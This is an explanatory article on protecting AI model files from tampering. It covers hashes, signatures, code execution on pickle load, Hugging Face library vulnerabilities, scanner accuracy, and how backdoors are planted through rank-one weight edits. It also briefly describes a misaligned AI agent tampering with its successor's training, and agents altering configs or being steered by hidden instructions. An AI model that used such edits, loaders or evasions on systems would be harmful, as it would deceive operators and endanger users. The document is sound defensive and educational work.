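# Protecting AI model files and scripts against unauthorised alteration

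## The files of an AI system and what it means to protect them

Protecting model files against unauthorised alteration is a branch of computer security. It aims to ensure that a deployed AI system remains the one its maker built and its operator chose. Anyone who can write to the system's files can change how it behaves, or use them to take over the machine that loads them. Most of the defences are older than modern AI. Software distributors have published digests and signatures for decades, and server administrators have long compared their files with known good copies. These practices are harder to apply to trained models, because nobody can tell by reading a file of learned numbers whether the numbers are the right ones.

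The system is usually a large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots and coding assistants. Its core is the weights, the numbers set during training. An operator needs much more than the weights to run a working service, and most of it is stored alongside them on disk.

### What is on the disk

The file names below follow the conventions of Hugging Face, the company that runs the most widely used model hub (a public site for downloading models). The operator adds most of the files in the lower rows.

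| Part | Typical form | What it controls |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | `model-00001-of-00004.safetensors` and further pieces, called shards | The learned numbers that turn input into output |
| Index | `model.safetensors.index.json` | Which shard holds which group of weights |
| Configuration | `config.json` | The architecture: number of layers, attention heads, vocabulary size |
| Generation settings | `generation_config.json` | How the system picks each next piece of text, and when it stops |
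| Tokenizer | `tokenizer.json`, `tokenizer_config.json` | How text becomes tokens, the numbered pieces that a model reads |
| Chat template | `chat_template.jinja`, or a field in `tokenizer_config.json` | How a conversation becomes a single sequence of tokens |
| Adapters | `adapter_model.safetensors`, `adapter_config.json` | Small extra weights that modify a larger model |
| System prompt | A text file, a setting or a database entry | The operator's standing instructions to the model |
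| Inference and start-up scripts | Python and shell files | Which files load, with what options, and what happens to each request |
| Libraries | Installed packages | The code that reads the files and does the arithmetic |
| Container image | A layered archive | The packaged environment in which all of this runs |

PaddleNLP's *Qwen2.5-7B Files*, a listing for an older model from Alibaba, shows four weight shards of 3.3 to 3.7 gigabytes, about 14 gigabytes together, and a `config.json` of 680 bytes. The small file is also part of the model, because the loading program reads it to find the number of layers to build and, in Hugging Face's library, the kind of tokenizer to use. *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting* (2026) likens the file to `package.json`, which lists a JavaScript package's name and the other packages it needs.

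*Hugging Face Model Repositories* (2026) points out that neither the configuration nor the weights fully define the computation. The names in a weights file are only conventions until code interprets them, and that code comes from the installed library or from custom Python files shipped with the model. The same weights can therefore amount to a different system if the library is altered.

A language model, even one trained for conversation, only continues a sequence of tokens. The chat template converts a list of messages, each with a role (user, assistant, or system for the operator's instructions), into one sequence with special markers between them. Hugging Face's *Chat templates* compares Mistral-7B-Instruct and Zephyr-7B, two models fine-tuned (trained further for a narrower purpose) from the same base. They use different markers, and the guide warns that the wrong ones would make such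 models drastically worse. The template can also be stored in more than one place. AWS's *Handling Custom Chat Templates and Tokenizers* accepts either a separate file or a field in the tokenizer's configuration, and recommends using only one of the two. Anyone listing the files to protect has to know which one the server reads. The system prompt is even easier to overlook, because it is usually part of the operator's application and a check of the downloaded model's folder will miss it.

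Adapters come from a form of fine-tuning that takes less compute because the developer leaves the large model unchanged and trains a small set of extra weights to go on top. Hugging Face's *Quicktour* gives an example in which the adapter is about 6 megabytes and the full model about 700. The adapter is stored with a file called `adapter_config.json`. According to Hugging Face's *Parameter-efficient fine-tuning*, the loading function reads the base model's name from a field in this file and loads that model automatically. One line of text can therefore determine which base model the machine runs.

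An AI system's files also include the libraries it depends on. Cesarano and Monperrus (2026), in *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems*, measured a reference stack of 48 open-source projects in production use. The projects declare 4,664 direct dependencies. Including indirect dependencies brings the total to 11,508 packages and roughly 392 million lines of code. The stack covers everything from data collection to serving, so a machine that only answers requests should carry less of it, though still far more code than any operator will read.

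Cesarano and Monperrus also distinguish *symbolic* files from *trained* ones. Scripts, templates and container images are symbolic, which means a competent person can open them and work out what they do, or rebuild them from source. Weights and adapters are trained, and inspection alone does not reveal their behaviour. The researchers' claim that one can verify symbolic files by hash but not trained ones is too strong as it stands. A hash works on a weights file as it does on any other, but it cannot confirm that the file came out of the training run its maker describes, because nobody can repeat such a run and get the same bits.

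### Integrity, and why theft has had more attention

Files have integrity when they are exactly what their authorised maker or operator intended. Security engineers group integrity with confidentiality, which means that only authorised people can read the data, and availability, which means that the system works when someone needs it. Banerjee and Aarne (2026) give an example of each failure in *AI Integrity*. Confidentiality fails when a thief copies the weights, integrity fails when an attacker plants a backdoor (hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger), and availability fails when a flood of traffic knocks out the data centre.

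Their own definition of integrity is wider than the one above because it includes the training data and the machines that do the training. Under their definition, a model that learned a backdoor from poisoned web pages lacks integrity even if its files haven't changed since release. File checks address only the narrower property. They can establish that a file is unchanged, which is very useful, but not whether it was sound to begin with.

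Banerjee and Aarne argue that integrity gets too little attention compared with confidentiality and availability, and the main framework for protecting weights supports their view. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by the American research organisation RAND, covers only theft, copying and mimicry. It acknowledges that integrity matters but leaves it out of scope. RAND's follow-up, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), extends the framework to techniques and know-how, but again focuses on keeping them secret.

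Some protections against theft, such as limits on who can log in to the servers, also protect against alteration, but others do not. RAND observes that frontier models take up terabytes, which makes an unauthorised copy easier to notice or block. Size does not help in this way against tampering, because the attacker only has to get a little data in, such as a 6-megabyte adapter or a new sentence in the system prompt. RAND also reasons that once a developer has released a model to the public, there is no further value in securing particular copies of it. This is true for secrecy but not for integrity, because a firm that runs a freely downloadable model still has good reason to care whether its own copy is genuine.

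### Digests and signatures

The basic tool for detecting a change to a file is the cryptographic hash function. It takes a file of any length and computes a short value of fixed length, called the digest. The same bytes always give the same digest. A common function, SHA-256, produces 256 bits, usually written as 64 characters. The digest of the five-letter text `hello` begins `2cf24dba5fb0a30e`. Capitalising the first letter changes a single bit, and the digest of `Hello` begins `185f8db32271fe25`. Changing one bit in a 3.7-gigabyte shard also produces a different digest.

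To alter a file without changing its digest, an attacker would have to match one particular value out of 2<sup>256</sup>, or about 10<sup>77</sup>, and no publicly known method does meaningfully better than guessing. An operator can therefore keep the digest, which is only a few dozen characters long, in a safe place and later use it to check gigabytes of data.

A digest depends only on a file's bytes, so a mismatch looks the same whether someone has replaced the model or an editor has added a space. *Delta Tokenizer* (2026), which describes software for splitting text into tokens, reports how often harmless mismatches occur. Its developers compared tokenizer files in public repositories with eleven reference copies. In 146 repositories the file had the same digest as one of the eleven. In another 48 the bytes differed although the tokenizer was the same, and in 46 of those the cause was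 formatting or an older way of writing the same fields. Digests remain just as useful for detecting change, but someone has to decide what each change means.

Another weakness of a bare digest is that, if it sits on the same server as the file, an intruder who replaces the file can replace the digest too. A digital signature addresses this with a pair of keys. The maker signs with a private key, which is kept secret, and anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the signature belongs to that maker and to those bytes. *Sentry* (2025), a paper on authenticating machine-learning files, describes the usual procedure. The signing program hashes the content and signs the digest. The user then hashes the received copy and verifies the signature against the result. If the signature is valid, the user knows that the holder of the key vouched for this exact file, but not whether the holder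 was honest, careful, or still the only one with the key.

### From training to memory

Suppose a laboratory trains and publishes a language model, which a hospital later uses to summarise letters. Many people handle the model's files before they reach the hospital.

During training, the program keeps rewriting the weights and saves copies, called checkpoints, to shared storage. Staff with write access, outsiders who have got into the laboratory's network, and AI coding agents running with an engineer's permissions can all alter a checkpoint. Digests help less at this stage because, as Banerjee and Aarne note, constantly changing weights leave no stable reference to check against. They suggest storing a snapshot of every training step but concede that this would probably create major storage bottlenecks.

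The weights stop changing at publication. An employee or an automated pipeline exports the final checkpoint, adds the configuration and tokenizer files, and uploads them all to a hub. Anyone who controls the pipeline or holds the upload password can substitute files. Publication is also a good time for the laboratory to record a reference digest, which later checks use for comparison. Those checks won't detect any tampering that happened before the digest was recorded.

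On the hub, a third party holds the files. An intruder there could serve altered files to everyone or to selected customers, and someone who had stolen the laboratory's account could do much the same without breaking into the hub. The laboratory may also upload a new version under the old name. Hugging Face lets users request a version by branch, tag or commit hash. Only the commit hash always refers to the same files, because the owner can repoint a branch or tag.

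The hospital may well not get the model directly from the laboratory. A Google post from April 2025 describes a typical chain in which one team trains a large general model, another fine-tunes it, and the result goes into an application. These teams may belong to different companies and pass the model along through a hub. Fine-tuning the full model produces new weights, so the laboratory's digest no longer matches, and the company that did the fine-tuning has to vouch for the new version. Each download also gives an attacker another chance to alter the files, through a tampered mirror or a shared cache.

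Once on the hospital's disk, the files may stay there for months. Administrators can write to them, and so can an intruder who has taken over an administrator's account or any AI agent that the hospital lets manage its servers. A script then loads the files into memory, and in some formats loading a file can itself run code. A file can also change after it passes a check but before it is used. After loading, the system answers requests using the copy in memory, which may no longer match the file on disk.

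Banerjee and Aarne consider states the most likely attackers, with insiders and terrorist groups moderately likely. Among insiders they single out executives, who can often override security controls. They leave out financially motivated criminals because they think corrupting a model is less profitable than stealing it or holding a company to ransom. That seems plausible for attacks on a model's behaviour, but not for attacks through the software around it. Cesarano and Monperrus describe how, early in 2026, attackers published a backdoored release of LiteLLM, a library that programs use to call language models. The release copied out cloud credentials and login keys, which are clearly useful to thieves.

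The remaining attacker on Banerjee and Aarne's list is a misaligned AI agent, one whose goals differ from what its developers intended and which might tamper with the training of its successor. When they wrote, they thought that models probably could not yet do this but might be able to in the near future. That estimate is not a safe basis for setting an agent's permissions today. An agent with write access can also do harm without having goals of its own. An outsider can steer it with instructions hidden in a web page it reads, or it may edit a configuration file just to get a failing job to run, which changes the file's digest just as a malicious edit would.

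### What a check has to settle

Judging any check on such files requires knowing what it compares them with, when it runs, who runs it, and what happens if it finds a mismatch.

*BadEngram* (2026), a paper on attacking models that have a built-in memory component, supplies a small verifier that compares a model's files with a signed manifest, which is a list of the files with the digest of each. The user runs the verifier before loading the model, and it rejects the model if any file is missing, added or modified. In the paper's test, it passed the clean model and rejected the attacked one. According to the paper, the verifier does not catch files that were already malicious when the maker signed them, a compromised signer or build pipeline, or anything that changes after the check.

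The comparison protects only the files it covers. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) examined the common practice of signing only the weights or the packaged programs, and found that an attack could work through the unsigned templates and metadata. Signing the whole bundle and verifying it when the model runs would have prevented the attack, but the paper notes that publishers on open hubs rarely do this.

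Google recommends verifying a model when it is uploaded to a hub, when an operator selects it for deployment, and when it is used as the starting point for more training. Banerjee and Aarne also want repeated checks on models already in service, ideally through a hardware-enforced channel. Who runs the check matters as much as when it runs, because a script on the hospital's server won't stop an administrator or an agent who can edit both the script and the weights.

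The response to a failed check is the easiest part to leave vague. A verifier that refuses to load the model is safe, but it may take a service down because someone reformatted a tokenizer file. One that only logs the failure keeps the service up, but staff will probably stop reading the log if most entries turn out to be harmless.

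## How loading a model file can run code, and how this compares with software packages

Before a program can use a model, it has to turn the stored file back into objects in memory, a step called deserialisation. For some formats this means little more than copying numbers. Other formats contain instructions that the program carries out to load the file, so anyone who wrote or altered the file can run code on the machine that loads it. In the earlier hospital example, an intruder who could change only the weights file might still be able to run commands on the server the next time the service started.

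### Pickle, a format made of instructions

Pickle is Python's built-in format for saving objects, and PyTorch, the main library for building neural networks, uses it to save models. A pickle file is a small program. *PICKLEBALL* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes the simple interpreter inside Python that runs it. The interpreter keeps a stack of values, and instructions can take values off the top or add new ones there. When the program ends, the value on top of the stack is the loaded object.

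The complex number 3 + 4i makes a harmless example. Apart from a header and some bookkeeping, its pickle file consists of these instructions:

| Instruction | What the interpreter does | Stack afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| `GLOBAL builtins complex` | Finds the Python function called `complex` | `complex` |
| `BINFLOAT 3.0` | Adds a number | `complex`, 3.0 |
| `BINFLOAT 4.0` | Adds a number | `complex`, 3.0, 4.0 |
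| `TUPLE2` | Bundles the top two values | `complex`, (3.0, 4.0) |
| `REDUCE` | Calls the function with the bundled values | 3 + 4i |
| `STOP` | Returns the top value | |

Python saves the number this way because calling `complex` again is an easy way to rebuild it. A programmer who writes a more complicated class can choose another function to rebuild its objects, and Python then writes that function's name and arguments into the file. Machine-learning libraries rebuild a model's arrays of weights the same way.

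The `GLOBAL` instruction is dangerous because it accepts the name of any function that Python can import. If it names the function that passes commands to the operating system, `REDUCE` runs a command. The command runs during loading, before the model receives any input, and with all the permissions of the person or service that loads the file. The remaining instructions can still rebuild a working model, so testing the model's answers may reveal nothing unusual.

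*DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) sorts the risky instructions into those that import a function or class, those that call one, and those that alter an existing object. The last group matters because the altered object may belong to the running Python program rather than to the model.

People have written publicly about these dangers since 2011, according to Kellas and colleagues, and researchers have since found pickle models on Hugging Face that steal credentials or give an outsider remote control of the machine. The format remains common. In March 2025, Kellas and colleagues found pickle files in 44.9% of repositories with at least 1,000 downloads a month. Repositories that offered only pickle accounted for more than 400 million downloads a month. Qin and colleagues applied a similar download threshold but counted only repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026, and found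 pickle in 9.3%. Pickle seems to be less common in new repositories, though the two groups identified pickle files in different ways and the older repositories can still be downloaded.

### Safetensors and restricted loading

Hugging Face released the safetensors format in September 2022 to prevent model files from running code when loaded. A safetensors file starts with a header that lists each array's name, number type, shape and position, followed by the raw numbers. The format has no instruction for importing or calling anything. Kellas and colleagues note that independent auditors have reviewed it. They also know of no dangerous operations in GGUF, a 2023 format designed for fast loading of large language models.

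If the hospital accepts only safetensors weights, an intruder who alters the weights file can't use it to run code unless the loader has a bug. The intruder can still change the model's behaviour by changing the numbers in that file, and can still alter other files in the folder, which may include an old pickle copy of the model. Publishers who convert a model to safetensors often keep the pickle version for older software, and Kellas and colleagues counted 1.7 billion monthly downloads of repositories that held both. They also found fine-tuned versions of recent language models that came with an extra pickle file recording the training settings. Operators don't need this file and should delete it.

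The alternative is to keep pickle but restrict what it may call. PyTorch has a "weights-only" loader, on by default since version 2.6, which permits only a short list of functions needed to rebuild arrays of numbers. This works well for models that need nothing else, but Kellas and colleagues examined 1,426 popular pickle-only repositories and found that 219 of them (15.4%) held at least one model the loader would reject. Users can add functions to the list but must work out alone which ones are safe. Some libraries avoid this work by turning the restriction off. The loading function in flair, a text-processing library, does this, so anyone who follows its documentation loads unrestricted pickle without choosing to.

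Even when the restriction works, the model still needs the code for its architecture. In *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models*, Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues (2025) point out that if this code comes from the same untrusted publisher, the risk has only moved from the model file to the code. Code from an established library is safer, but if the architecture is unusual, the publisher may well supply the code as scripts in the repository.

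### Scripts and settings in the repository

Hugging Face's loading functions can run such scripts. Users consent to this by turning on a setting called `trust_remote_code`, which is off by default. The Hacker News' *Hugging Face Diffusers Flaws Could Let Model Repositories Execute Arbitrary Code* (2026) describes the version of this setting in Diffusers, Hugging Face's library for models that generate images, video and audio. With the setting on, the library runs Python code from the model's repository during loading. Turning it on therefore amounts to installing software from that publisher. Unless the user also requests a fixed commit hash, the setting also permits any code the publisher later adds to the repository.

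Leaving the setting off protects the user only if the library checks it on every path that can run code. In 2026 researchers found several paths that lacked this check.

The most instructive example is CVE-2026-4372, a vulnerability in Transformers, Hugging Face's library for language models. CERT.hr's *CVE-2026-4372*, the Croatian computer emergency team's copy of the entry in the public vulnerability catalogue, explains that an attacker could name a repository in an internal field of `config.json`. When someone loaded the model with the standard command, the library downloaded Python code from that repository and ran it with the user's full permissions. SC Media's *Critical vulnerability in Hugging Face Transformers library allowed arbitrary code execution* adds that this worked even with `trust_remote_code` explicitly turned off.

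The description lists every version before 5.3.0 as vulnerable. SC Media lists only versions from 4.56.0 onwards, and only when an optional package called `kernels` is installed. The official record, MITRE's *CVE-2026-4372* (2026), scores the flaw 7.8 out of 10 and notes that the attacker needs someone to load the model. The American cybersecurity agency CISA added an entry on 26 May 2026 that lists no exploitation. It did so two days after the record became public, according to the dates in GCVE (2026), another vulnerability database, so the entry is little evidence of whether the flaw was exploited later.

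This case is difficult to catch by checking files. The malicious part of the model was a line in a small configuration file, and the weights could have been genuine safetensors. A manifest that covered the configuration would have revealed the line if an intruder had added it after the maker recorded the digests. The manifest would not have covered the code that the line referred to, which was in someone else's repository and could be changed by its owner at any time. A server with no route to the internet could not have fetched that code.

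Zafran Security found three flaws in Diffusers with a similar effect. The library fetched a model in two separate requests and checked for custom code only at the first, so the files could change after the check. Hugging Face closed this gap in version 0.38.0, released in May 2026. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Bugs in Hugging Face Diffusers Bypass Custom Code Safeguard*, the fix moved the check to the point where the library loads the code. Zafran's researchers blamed a habit of treating files from model repositories as "passive data".

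CERT/CC's *Hugging Face Transformers library writes remote code to disk* (2026) reports a milder fault, in Transformers 4.49.0 to 5.8.1. The library saves one of a repository's Python files to the local cache before asking the user for consent to run it. If the user refuses, the file does not run and the user is not directly at risk. But the unapproved code is already on the disk, and an integrity check that covers the cache folder will report a file that nobody at the hospital put there.

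### Flaws in the loaders of safer formats

Some formats are meant to keep the whole model in one file, as pickle does, but store only data. Keras, a library for building neural networks, saves a model as an archive in which a JSON file (structured plain text) describes the layers, and its `safe_mode` setting is supposed to block embedded code. Skops, from Hugging Face, saves models from scikit-learn, a library for more traditional machine learning, and relies on the user to approve any unfamiliar type of object. Digregorio and colleagues read the source code of both and found six previously unknown flaws, each of which allowed a crafted model to run arbitrary code while loading.

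In Keras, the loader took names from the JSON file and looked up the Python objects they referred to, but did not adequately check that they were layers. The developers responded by limiting the lookup to a list of trusted modules, mostly Keras's own. The researchers then showed that an attacker could misuse functions inside Keras, and the developers had to tighten the rule again. In the third Keras flaw, the loader ignored `safe_mode` for files in an older format, so a user who had turned it on got no protection and no warning. Two of the Skops flaws arose because the loader checked some parts of the file but used others. In the third, a feature for writing a model's documentation fell back to pickle-based loading without any warning to the user. The developers have fixed all six flaws, but the fixes help only people who update. When the researchers looked, Keras versions from 2023 still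 had more downloads than most newer releases.

JSON cannot run anything by itself, but these JSON files describe Python objects, and the loader has to build whatever they describe. The more kinds of object a format can describe, the more a loader has to check. Google's security team told the researchers that "Loading untrusted models is like running untrusted code", and that it would no longer treat `safe_mode` as a security boundary. This warning is good advice for any format that can describe arbitrary Python objects, but it is too broad for model files in general, since a safetensors file describes only arrays. ONNX, which represents a model as a graph of predefined operations, falls in between. Digregorio and colleagues consider arbitrary code execution unlikely with ONNX, though the format supports fewer models.

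They also surveyed 53 people who had loaded or shared models. Shown a Keras loading command with `safe_mode` off, respondents rated their comfort at 4.5 out of 10 on average, and 44 of them worried about arbitrary code. With `safe_mode` on, the average rose to 7.8 and only 8 still worried. With PyTorch's weights-only setting, which restricts far more, the average rose only from 5.9 to 7.0. The name of a setting therefore seems to influence people at least as much as what it does, although the sample was small and the researchers recruited it through social media and personal contacts.

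### Scanners and tailored loading rules

Model hubs cannot choose what their users upload, so they scan it. A simple scanner flags any pickle file that references a function on a deny-list of dangerous functions. Other scanners flag any function that is not on a list of permitted ones, or use both lists.

With Hugging Face's permission, Digregorio and colleagues tested its built-in scanners on eleven files, several weeks after the flaws in Keras and Skops became public. Seven of the files were malicious. Hugging Face labelled four of these "Unsafe" and two "Safe", and one never received a label because it stayed in a scanner's queue. Both malicious files labelled "Safe" were Skops models, a format that none of the scanners supported, so a label such as "not checked" would have been more accurate. Two of the four harmless files contained a custom layer that did nothing, and Hugging Face labelled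 both "Unsafe". Of the 53 survey respondents, 39 said they would feel more comfortable loading a model from a hub with scanners.

Determined attackers can make malicious files that are harder to detect than those test files. *The Art of Hide and Seek* (Liu, Meng and colleagues, 2025) found that existing scanners missed most of the attack variants it tested.

PickleBall, built by Kellas and colleagues, replaces the single list of permitted functions with one for each library. It analyses the library's source code to find every type of object that the library's models can contain and every function needed to rebuild them. The analysis takes a median of 14 seconds and needs repeating only when the library changes. PickleBall then replaces Python's own pickle loader and enforces the list. If a file refers to something outside the list, PickleBall substitutes an inert placeholder and stops only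 if the program tries to use it. This allows an otherwise acceptable model to load even if it contains a leftover record from training.

DITTO, a scanner from Qin and colleagues, checks how a file uses a function as well as which function it names. It finds the pickle programs in a model file the way the real loading library would, then simulates their instructions without carrying out the dangerous ones. It keeps only the risky steps from the simulation and the earlier steps they depend on, which cuts the average record from 2,995 steps to 404. A language model then classifies the remaining steps as ordinary rebuilding of saved data or an attack.

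One example is `getattr`, a Python function that fetches a named part of an object. Scanners flag it because attackers find it useful. In a file of YOLO11, a popular image-recognition model, it only fetches a method belonging to one of the model's own parts. Three older scanners flagged the file as unsafe, while DITTO classified it as harmless.

The table gives results from two sets of files. Kellas and colleagues used 252 harmless and 84 malicious models, and Qin and colleagues used 959 harmless and 92 malicious ones. The larger set includes the smaller, except that Qin and colleagues removed one file from the malicious group after running it in isolation and finding nothing wrong. For the two loaders, a false alarm means a harmless model would not load.

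| Tool | How it decides | False alarms, 336 files | Missed, 336 files | False alarms, 1,051 files | Missed, 1,051 files |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | Scanner with a deny-list | 6.3% | 10.7% | 4.9% | 8.4% |
| ModelTracer | Loads the file and watches for listed actions | 0% | 47.6% | – | – |
| PickleScan | Scanner with both kinds of list | – | – | 28.7% | 0% |
| Fickling | Scanner with a list of permitted functions | – | – | 99.5% | 1.2% |
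| Weights-only loader | One list of permitted functions | 37.7% | 0% | – | – |
| PickleBall | A list for each library | 20.2% | 0% | – | – |
| DITTO | Simulation and a language model | – | – | 0.7% | 0% |

The percentages make ModelScan look better than it should because they leave out the files it failed to process, about a fifth of the larger set. ModelTracer raised no false alarms, but it has to load a file to test it, so nobody should run it outside an isolated machine.

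False alarms matter a great deal on a hub because it holds so many files. Qin and colleagues found 9,544 pickle files in the recent repositories they examined. If nearly all of these are harmless, PickleScan would falsely flag roughly 2,700 of them and DITTO about 70, given their error rates. Hugging Face's scan, which uses PickleScan, had marked 2,998 of the files "caution" and 21 "unsafe". Qin and colleagues counted all 21 as benign.

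The zeros in the "missed" columns are also uncertain. A tool that found all 92 malicious files could still have a true miss rate of about 3%, even if future attacks resemble past ones. Kellas and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker might build something harmful entirely out of functions that PickleBall permits, though they knew of no such attack. DITTO's results also depend on which language model it uses. With GPT-4.1-nano in place of the default, it missed 24 of the 92 malicious files, mostly demonstrations that did no real damage, while with Gemini-3.1-flash-lite it made no errors. The language model also reads text that the attacker wrote, which may include instructions to the model. DITTO withstood one preliminary test of this kind, but its developers do not claim that it would withstand a more skilful attempt.

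For a deployed service, a restrictive loader is a better choice than a scanner. If the loader wrongly rejects a harmless model, the model visibly fails to load and an engineer investigates, whereas a malicious model that a scanner misses can run the attacker's code. PickleBall is most useful where the standard weights-only loader rejects every model. It loaded 17 of 18 flair models, while the weights-only loader loaded none. It did much worse with the YOLO11 family, loading only 15 of 51 models. An operator who can get the same model in safetensors format doesn't need to choose between a restrictive loader and a scanner.

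### How developers use models that scanners have flagged

Warnings about a model have an effect only if someone acts on them. *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain* (Nguyen, Le and Babar, 2026) searched open-source code on GitHub for the names of 16,977 Hugging Face models that the security firm Protect AI had flagged in its public database. It found 3,757 of the models in use, in 21,313 places across 5,040 repositories. It also found references to flagged models in 1,239 web applications hosted on Hugging Face.

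A flag does not prove that a model is malicious. The most frequently mentioned model on the list, with 976 mentions, is one that Hugging Face made to test its own software. The flagged model with the most fine-tuned descendants is YOLO11, the source of Qin and colleagues' example of a harmless file that scanners wrongly flag. Protect AI's scanner was also one of those that flagged the do-nothing layer in Digregorio and colleagues' tests. Some of the 16,977 are certainly dangerous, but the study does not establish how many.

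Its findings on how developers load models are more reliable, because they don't depend on whether any particular model is malicious. Nguyen and colleagues analysed 1,156 Python files, leaving out tests, and traced how the model's name reached the function that downloads or loads it. None of the recurring code patterns included a check of the model's provenance or a hash comparison. Where the code had a condition before loading, it served a practical purpose, such as finding out whether a copy was already in the cache. An analysis of common patterns would miss a project that verifies its models in an unusual way, or a check that runs elsewhere, for instance when a company copies models to an internal server. The researchers say that validation may not be entirely absent.

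They also found 553 calls that would expose the user to the specific problem for which a model had been flagged. Of these, 272 used functions with no safeguard against malicious pickle files, and 261 left out or turned off an available safeguard. The second figure probably overstates the danger to people with current software, because it includes calls to PyTorch's loader that do not specify the weights-only setting, which PyTorch has applied by default since version 2.6. The danger is less doubtful for the 48 calls that explicitly set `trust_remote_code` to true.

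### A model file beside a software package

Nguyen and colleagues compare this unfavourably with npm and PyPI, the public registries for JavaScript and Python packages. The comparison is good, but npm and PyPI are not better on every point.

Installing a package may run scripts, and using it always runs its code. This is widely known, and companies have rules about who may add a package. Whether a model file runs code when loaded depends on its format, the loader's settings and the other files in the repository. A download with safetensors weights and a standard architecture can be safer than a package because it contains no program. One that uses pickle or is loaded with `trust_remote_code` is as dangerous as a package, but companies often treat it as data and don't apply their software rules to it.

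Package managers can record the exact version and hash of every dependency in a lockfile and refuse anything that does not match. Hugging Face users can fix a model repository to a specific commit hash, which Nguyen and colleagues overlook when they write that no mechanism binds a model's name to a verified hash. But using commit hashes is optional, and each one covers only one repository. A base model named in an adapter's configuration, or anything else a script downloads, needs its own fixed version.

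Signatures work the same way for model files and software packages, though publishers on open model hubs rarely sign the whole bundle. A signature identifies the source of any code that runs when a file is loaded, but it has no effect on whether code runs.

Flaws spread differently in models than in software packages. A program that depends on a faulty package can usually get the repair by updating, and its developers can use tools such as `npm audit` and `pip-audit` to find out when they need to. A fine-tuned model is a copy, so it stays as it was even if the maker of the original replaces a pickle file with a safetensors one. Nguyen and colleagues found 24 models derived from a flagged text classifier called `distilbert-student`, and only four had moved to safetensors. Across all the flagged models, they counted 419 derivatives, of which 43 were also flagged. The real number of flagged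 derivatives may be higher, because most of the classifier's derivatives had never been scanned. However, inheritance does not explain most of the flags, since only 57 of the 3,765 flagged models that declared a parent had one that was also flagged.

Model files differ from software packages most in how much a reviewer can read. A developer who updates a package can compare the old and new source line by line. Few people do this for every dependency, but someone who suspects a problem can check the changes. Reviewers can also read a model's scripts and configuration, and can use a tool to list a pickle file's instructions without running them. They can't review the weights this way, and an attacker who alters the weights doesn't need to run any code. A round of full fine-tuning can change nearly every number in the file, so a reviewer who compares the two versions sees billions of small differences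 with no visible meaning.

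## Changing a model's behaviour by editing or swapping its weights

An intruder can change what a model writes by changing the numbers in its safetensors file, and a malware scanner won't detect this because the file contains no code. If a hospital's model overstates the maximum dose of a painkiller as a result, a doctor may act on the wrong dose. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) recommends malware scanning as the first line of defence against harmful code in model files, but treats behaviour hidden in the weights as a separate problem because no malicious code runs.

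The damage from altered weights can go beyond wrong answers. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (2026), a paper on detecting backdoors, notes that language models increasingly call external tools and handle sensitive data. An altered model with that access could use ordinary tool calls to do much of what a malicious pickle file does while loading.

### From random damage to a complete replacement

| Change | What the attacker does | Effect on the model |
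|---|---|---|
| Random damage | Sets weights to zero or adds noise to them | It gets worse at most tasks |
| Targeted edit | Computes a small change to chosen weights | Its answers on one subject change for everyone who asks |
| Inserted backdoor | Trains or edits the model to react to a trigger | It misbehaves only when the input contains the trigger |
| Model swap | Replaces the weights file with another model's | It does whatever the attacker's model does |

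An attacker can insert a backdoor by making a targeted edit to a model's weights. *LLM Poisoning* (Trodet, 2025) gives the example of a coding model that writes insecure code whenever a particular company's name appears in the request.

*DualEdit* (2025), a paper on backdoors that switch off a model's refusals, formally defines the attacker's goal. Let f be the original model, f′ the altered one, x an input and b the trigger. The attacker wants f′ to comply with a harmful request when b is added to it, and f′(x) ≈ f(x) for every input without b. A tester who does not know b will therefore see a model that behaves like the original.

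An attacker who swaps a model can prepare the replacement on their own machines, so they need access to the victim's only long enough to overwrite a file. If they make the replacement by fine-tuning the original, it has the same architecture, and the array names and shapes, file size and configuration can all stay the same.

### How one matrix update changes one answer

The best-known editing methods use the way a transformer, the design behind most current language models, recalls facts. A transformer represents each token of text as a list of numbers, and each of its layers adds something to those numbers. Within a layer, attention moves information between tokens, while the feed-forward network works on each token separately. Trodet compares this network to a lookup table. The network's first matrix checks the token's numbers against many learned patterns, and the match strengths form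 a list called the key, k. Its last matrix, W, turns the key into a value, Wk, which the layer adds to the token's numbers. If the key corresponds to the Space Needle, the value may contribute "Seattle".

To find the layer to edit, an attacker can scramble the numbers that represent the subject of a sentence, so that the model no longer gives the right answer, and then restore the original numbers one place at a time to see which one brings back the right answer. Trodet did this on Llama-3.1-8B, a model from Meta with 8 billion weights, using a sentence about a company's home country. Restoring the output of the feed-forward networks in the middle layers, at the last token of the company's name, made the model answer correctly again.

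The attacker then replaces W with

W′ = W + uvᵀ

where u and v are lists of numbers and uvᵀ is the matrix made by multiplying every entry of u by every entry of v. Mathematicians call this a rank-one update, the simplest kind of low-rank update. For any key k, the new output is W′k = Wk + u(v·k), and v·k is a single number that measures how strongly the key matches v. The attacker chooses v so that this number is 1 for the target key and close to 0 for others, and sets u to the difference between the value they want and the current one.

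For example, let W have the rows (2, 1) and (0, 3), and suppose the attacker wants the key (1, 0) to produce (0, 5). W currently maps this key to (2, 0), so u = (−2, 5) and v = (1, 0), and the edited matrix W′ has the rows (0, 1) and (5, 3).

| Key | Output of W | Output of W′ |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0), the target | (2, 0) | (0, 5) |
| (0, 1), unrelated | (1, 3) | (1, 3) |
| (0.1, 1), slightly similar to the target | (1.2, 3) | (1, 3.5) |

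In a real model many keys partly resemble the target, so v needs more care. Han, Nebelung and colleagues (2024), in *Medical large language models are susceptible to targeted misinformation attacks*, use a formula from ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), a method published in 2022:

v = C⁻¹k / (kᵀC⁻¹k)

Here C is the covariance matrix of the keys, which describes how their entries vary together. Dividing by kᵀC⁻¹k makes v·k exactly 1 for the target, and C⁻¹ reduces the edit's effect on patterns that keys commonly share. The attacker finds the desired value by gradient descent, adjusting it step by step to make the false answer as likely as possible.

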